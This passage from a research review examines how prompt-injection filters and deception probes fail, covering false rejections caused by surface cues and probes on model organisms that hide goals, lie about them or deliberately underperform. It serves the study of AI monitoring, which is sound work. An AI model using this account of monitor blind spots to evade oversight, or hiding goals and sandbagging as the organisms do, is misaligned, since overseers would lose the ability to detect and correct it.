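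A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold at which the DeBERTa-v3 filter still did well on ordinary data, and the lowest false rejection rate on outside prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. Many of the wrongly rejected prompts had scores near the maximum.

One likely cue is phrasing that resembles an instruction, such as "act as a" followed by a role. The DeBERTa-v3 filter rejected 59% of outside prompts with such phrasing and 25% of the others. Other features those prompts share could also explain this difference, but Shire and Kim also edited prompts directly. The filter rejected 38% of a full set of harmless prompts. When they took prompts from that set and put an official-looking instruction in front, it rejected 92%, and when they wrapped prompts in JSON, a common data format, it rejected 72%. Shire and Kim caution that the added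 instruction might change what a prompt means, and nobody independently checked that the edited prompts were still harmless.

### A shortcut that the pooled score rewards

A new shortcut can appear while developers are improving a filter. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 and tested it after each of three passes through the training data. The test documents came from eight sources, including Wikipedia. The pooled score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall over all sources.

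| | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled F1 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Harmless Wikipedia pages rejected | 0% | 31.1% | 47.2% |
| All harmless documents rejected | 0.05% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

A developer who chose by pooled F1 would pick the version that rejects nearly half of all harmless Wikipedia pages. The false rejection rate never exceeded 3% on any other source. F1 still rose because the filter caught more attacks overall and Wikipedia pages made up at most about a tenth of the harmless documents. The developer would have had some warning from the pooled false rejection rate, but would need a breakdown by source to locate the problem.

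The filter also got better at catching attacks placed in Wikipedia pages. It caught between a quarter and a third of them after one pass and more than three quarters after three. But its rejection rate for Wikipedia pages with attacks stayed roughly 25 to 33 points above its rate for those without, so it had mostly become more likely to reject any Wikipedia page. The early version isn't a good choice either for protecting a model that reads Wikipedia, because it misses most attacks there.

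### Unnatural edits and unsuspected cues

An edited input can be one that nobody would ever write, so a monitor's response to it may say little about ordinary use. This matters less for showing that a cue has an effect than for judging how many rejections it causes. If the cue effect is the same in use as in the test, then

extra false rejections = cue effect × share of harmless inputs that have the cue.

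For the invented filter, this is 20 points × 5%, or one point, which is the difference between its overall false rejection rate of 4% and its 3% rate on texts without "ignore". The share of texts containing the word has to be measured on real traffic, because some suspicious words are common in certain settings. Shire and Kim found terms such as "disregard" and "instructions" in 23% of their outside prompts, but they had selected those prompts for related topics.

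The complaint that researchers test only the cues they already suspect is harder to answer. A cue effect of zero for "ignore" leaves all other words and all non-word cues untested. Li and Liu partly avoided this limit by feeding their filter every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any rejection reveals a cue, even one nobody suspected. But this search can't find cues that depend on position, layout or a combination of words, and a filter may treat a word differently in isolation than in a sentence.

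Breaking results down by source can reveal unsuspected cues, as it did with Wikipedia, but it doesn't show which property of the pages the filter responds to. To test whether style is the cue, researchers could rewrite harmless Wikipedia pages in a different style while keeping their content, and rewrite other harmless texts in Wikipedia's style.

### Training on harmless examples that carry the cue

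The obvious repair is to add harmless examples containing the cue to the training data, so that the cue no longer identifies attacks. Li and Liu had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts using the words that their vocabulary search had found, then retrained the filter from scratch. False rejections on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing filter instead lowered false rejections only to 31.9%. A general method for reducing shortcuts lowered them to 13.3%, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues renamed the filter from InjecGuard to PIGuard in the published version of the study, *PIGuard* (2025).

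Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested the repaired filter on harmless requests to assistants for six subjects, such as travel and shopping, with trigger words from NotInject. They report that it rejected 98% to 99.7% of the requests in five subjects and 0.9% in the sixth, Python programming. Swapped labels are a likelier explanation than a failed repair, because the filter also reportedly accepted at least 98% of attacks in the same five subjects. Reversing its verdicts there would make it a nearly perfect detector. The results for another filter, Fmops, also suggest swapped labels, since it reportedly rejected nothing, although it had rejected 94% of NotInject in Li and Liu's tests.

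Kholkar and Ahuja then trained a separate filter for each of three of the subjects, using examples from that subject. The filters falsely rejected 0% to 2% of harmless requests and missed almost no attacks, but the same language model had generated both the training and the test examples. On NotInject, their approach had a false rejection rate of 21%, worse than the 12.7% of Li and Liu's filter.

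Shire and Kim show that such a repair can be narrow. They added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data of their DeBERTa-v3 filter. False rejections of prompts written for the test fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but those of outside prompts hardly changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. For DistilBERT, the rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on prompts written for the test and from 46.1% to 39.0% on outside ones. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 did not clearly change the results on outside prompts. The filters seem to have learned to recognise the style of the added examples, which resembled the prompts written for the test. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resemble the outside prompts, so better-chosen training data might still reduce false rejections of those prompts.

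Lek and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Most filters learn to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in given each label. It chooses the label that makes the actual words more probable, so the whole text contributes to the verdict. On all five detection benchmarks in the comparison, this worked better than using the same trained weights to predict the label directly. NotInject was not one of the five, so the new objective may not be the reason for LLaDA-Guard's zero false rejections there. Llama Guard 3, which predicts the label directly, had only one. LLaDA-Guard still rejected 12% of a different set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

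## Whether deception probes respond to lying or to its surface signs

False alarms are harder to identify for a deception probe than for an injection filter. People can read a rejected email and agree that it contains no attack. A deception probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model is lying, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. The text alone often doesn't show what the model believes, so researchers disagree about what deception probes detect and which of their alarms are false.

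### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Much of the dispute concerns the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
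3. Drop the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that the text stops before it becomes true or false.
4. Record the activations of one layer at each remaining token.
5. Train a weighted sum of these activations to predict which instruction the model received.

Both copies contain the same words, so the probe can't succeed by recognising false statements. But the deceptive instruction gives the model a reason to mislead, introduces dishonesty as a topic, and gives the model a dishonest character to play. The training labels can't separate these effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie.

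The instruction-trained probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. But *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's creators acknowledged their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

Their most quoted result, catching at least 96% of lies with a 1% false positive rate, also needs correcting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe classifies an answer by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs.

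### Honest answers that set off the alarm

Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on stress tests in which the model, Llama 3.3 70B, openly says false things or repeats someone else's lie without trying to fool anyone:

| Stress test | Example | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Calls the Mona Lisa unknown, adding "yeah right" | 87–100% for both probes |
| "Wrong answers only" game | Says the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% for both probes |
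| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's made-up excuse | 87–100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | Says the human eye can see evil spirits | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Visiting alien | Describes Earth's largest country | Below 36% for both probes |
| Paraphrase or translation | Rewords or translates a character's lie | Below 36% for both probes |

Both probes were also in the 87–100% range on counterfactual statements. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, incorrect information or text related to deception rather than to an intent to deceive. They caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

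The results don't show which of these cues matters. The model presumably knows that its sarcastic remarks and deliberate wrong answers are false, so a probe that detected known falsehoods would flag them even if it didn't respond to the topic of deception. In the recital, the model has no belief about whether a fictional student's grandmother had surgery, but its instructions call the excuse "fabricated". For the two-by-two design, the stress tests supply honest texts that carry a suspected cue, but not the same texts without it. An actor reciting a true excuse would be a useful comparison.

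The low rates are also ambiguous. In the published alien example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The paraphrase and translation examples surround the lie with honest comments about the task, which could lower the answer's average score. And because every case is honest, the tests can't show whether real lies would score higher.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar false alarms on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The instruction-trained probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX, which the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. On one set of questions about known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies more often than not. They suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the model is playing a role that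 is expected to lie.

### What different kinds of evidence can support

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence in research on humanlike failures such as deception:

- Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, under a stated way of measuring it.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters, such as misleading users, across reasonable variations of the setting.
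- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, by changing the supposed cause and testing other explanations.

A study can provide causal evidence about a narrow mechanism without first showing any wider harm. For example, when researchers removed a single direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, but its general abilities stayed nearly the same.

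The same distinction applies to claims about a probe. A high AUROC on labelled lies is behavioural evidence. The claim that the probe prevents harm in use needs functional evidence, and the claim that it responds to a model's intentions or beliefs needs causal evidence. The best causal test would change what the model believes while keeping its words the same. Pushing activations along the probe's direction can't replace this test because, as the robot policies showed, a direction can predict a behaviour without being the right one for producing it.

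### Knowing what the model believes

Testing whether a probe responds to lying or to its surface signs requires correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. They count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

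Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines to be let out to play may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play creates a different problem. In one benchmark scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and assured the President that a breached facility was secure. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the answer read like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write prompts like the benchmark's, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

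A prompt can also change what a model believes. When told in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

Labelling role-played answers as lies can favour a probe that detects role-play, much as ROUGE-L labels favoured hallucination detectors that responded to length.

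Researchers can avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the model knows that its statement is false. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that it still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may still know the right answer, or the trigger may have changed which answer it treats as right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a falsehood.

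Cooney and colleagues tried to establish beliefs in model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. They trained 13 from two related Qwen models. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, then tested the gender organisms on new tasks where the user's gender can affect the grammar, such as translating a sentence into French. The organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, though even a model that held the belief consistently wouldn't need it for every answer.

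Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can already expose. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly) was 0.82.

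An instruction-trained probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, which is close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. The probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, gave a model the hidden belief about gender, so its failure on that belief seems to come from the kind of lie and not from the training.

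### Training data in which the topic doesn't reveal the label

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. Their probes look for knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a web search.
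- The model states it when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model must have learned it to do well in training.

In the first case, anyone who reads the transcript can identify the falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such falsehoods contextual and the rest introspective, with falsehoods about well-known facts as a borderline case. They trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, which are easier to label in large numbers.

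Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. The researchers controlled for length and number of messages, so a probe can't use either to identify the falsehoods. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgments as the standard.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers varied both the original answer and the reply:

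| Original answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the word "yes" nor a deceptive original answer predicts the label. A probe that responded only to deception as a topic would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these transcripts. This removes a shortcut that instruction-trained probes can use, but a probe could still learn to detect replies that contradict earlier text without using any information about the model's beliefs. Tests on introspective falsehoods can check for this.

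The new probes also have more capacity. The main one, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. It has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a weighted sum on one layer. With enough training data, the probes also detected sabotage by AI agents well, often better than language models that read the agents' actions.

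### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the remaining transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. A baseline that saw only the words of the denial would have no basis for distinguishing them.

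But the two organisms differ in more than their goals. Training changed their weights in different ways, which could shift their activations even when neither is lying. Each organism also had its own separately trained probe, which could add another difference. Nobody trained the probes to tell the two organisms apart, so any effect of these differences on the scores would be accidental. With only one pair of models, though, a large accidental shift in the scores would have an even chance of looking like success, no matter how many transcripts were tested.

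Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed this with another comparison. They built the lying organism to have a goal that depends on one line of its prompt. If that line identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model answers questions about graphics processors by steering the user towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them out, and denies doing so. It behaves normally if the line identifies a free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free ones.

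The probe's score in this test is a difference. After the denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript with the reply "Yes" and subtract its score with the reply "No". Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. With one fixed threshold, the probe flagged these shares of denials:

| Customer | Goal in the question | Denial | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
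| Enterprise | Promoting Bird Labs | False | 94% |
| Enterprise | A goal the model doesn't have | True | At most 2% |
| Free | Promoting Bird Labs | True | 2% |

The weights and the probe are the same in all three rows, so differences between models can't explain the result. The type of customer and the subject of the question can't explain it either, since neither triggers the alarm by itself. This comparison is better evidence than the one between two organisms, because it changes the model's goal and holds nearly everything else fixed.

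Something besides lying still seems to affect the scores. With free customers, denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than other honest denials (AUROC 0.745), although they rarely triggered the alarm. The topic of Bird Labs may raise the score slightly, or a trace of the goal may remain active. The probe could also be responding to an active hidden goal that someone asks about, or to the act of concealing it, rather than to the denial being false.

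The organism can be used to test this because the researchers also trained it to reveal its goal when the user gives a password. If the probe flagged these confessions as well as the denials, it would be detecting the goal. If it flagged only the denials, it would be detecting either falsehood or concealment.

### Less clear results from other organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained, comparing each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The axial probe scored an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on six of the seven. These comparisons hold the weights fixed, but the lies and the honest denials concern different subjects. With the Bird Labs organism included, the median share of lies the probe caught at a 2% false positive rate was only 40%.

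The probe had little advantage over asking the model. The researchers measured how much more likely the model was to answer "No" than "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" This measure reached a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe. The result is some evidence that the model organisms represent their denials as false, but it also suggests that these lies are easy to expose. A future model that hid its goal better might be harder to expose.

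The exception was an organism that deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, for which the probe's AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. As evidence, they used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle also did worst on this organism, though its AUROC of 0.80 was higher than the probe's. When the researchers put an example of the organism's behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

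This explanation is possible but risky. The test included only lies that came with written reasoning revealing the goal. That reasoning counts as evidence of belief for the other organisms, so it is hard to dismiss it for the one organism on which the probe failed. The added example may also make the task easier, because the conversation now shows the organism doing what it later denies. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting a contradiction, as in its training data.

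The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the best probe in the earlier study, which Cooney and colleagues had trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the older one 0.75, but in this comparison the axial probe's transcripts included the organism's reasoning. Simple single-layer probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Both the new data and the larger probe may have helped, but the tests also used different questions and, in part, different base models.

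### Whether the effect of the prompt is evidence of intent

Natarajan and colleagues reach a conclusion about intent by a different route. They trained 2,000 instruction-based probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied four choices: the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the facts used as answers, the layer and the tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
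|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They infer that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of statements. They argue that changing the prompt from "overt lie" to "concealment" changes the intent, while using different facts changes only the content.

The percentages depend on how much the tested options differed. Suppose prompt A gives AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 with two sets of facts, and prompt B gives 0.60 and 0.62. The prompt then explains 99% of the variation. If B is instead a close rewording of A and gives 0.79 and 0.81, the prompt explains only 20%, although changing the facts still shifts the AUROC by 0.02. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for a wide range of behaviours, including forgery, hoaxes and white lies, but their training answers were all short factual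 statements, apart from one control set with no facts. Longer and more varied answers might have explained more of the variation.

The prompt would also have a large effect if the probes detected its wording, its topic or the character it describes, since all of these change along with the intended deception. The probes' false alarms on fiction and on the truthful Boeing answer fit these explanations better than the idea that they detect an intent to deceive.

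Some other results suggest that the probes' scores are connected with deception. Probes trained on non-deceptive contrasts, such as joking or role-play, gave scores that clustered separately from those of the deception probes. This makes it less likely that the deception probes detect only role-play. Natarajan and colleagues also built a test set for each of 16 types of deception. The probe trained on the matching type ranked among the top three on 8 of these sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. But they created the sets by prompting the model to deceive in the relevant way, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

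Probes trained on a test dataset separated its lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, while the standard instruction-trained probe averaged 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues take the varied results as evidence that there are many kinds of deception, but the same gap would also appear if each dataset had its own surface signs of lying.

Besides prompts for different types of deception, the study includes 34 pairs that express the plain contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words, which would allow a better test. If intent determines a probe's performance, these rewordings should produce similar probes. If the probes' results vary as much as those for different types of deception, wording is the likelier explanation.

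### Where the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement is about what a probe should detect. Someone who wants to detect intent to deceive will count an alarm on sarcasm as false, while someone who wants to detect known falsehoods has to decide whether a sarcastic remark counts as an assertion. Experiments can't settle what a probe should detect, but running the FIBS-trained probes on the stress tests of Gupta and colleagues could show whether they share the older probes' weaknesses. Researchers could add versions in which the actor recites a true excuse or the peasant says something correct. If the probes flagged the true and false versions equally often, they would be responding to the framing, whereas flagging only the false ones would mean they were detecting falsehood but not intent.

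The sides also disagree about whether the success with hidden goals shows that probes detect beliefs. Scoring the password confessions would test whether the probe detects the goal itself. Researchers could test whether it detects trained concealment by training a model organism to deny a goal it never had, with the same number and style of denials. A probe that detects beliefs should classify those denials as honest. Repeating the experiment with many model organisms would also show whether the Bird Labs result, which is much better than the others, is typical.

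The dispute over labels is the hardest to resolve. Researchers could decide in advance what counts as evidence of belief, using a model's behaviour, such as which French grammar it uses or which company it recommends, instead of its written reasoning. They could then score the model's denials and keep the labels even if a probe fails. This would test the explanation for the mathematics organism fairly, but it wouldn't remove the circularity. Researchers can't include a lie in the test set if it leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or other behaviour, and a probe's results on detectable lies may not carry over to such lies.
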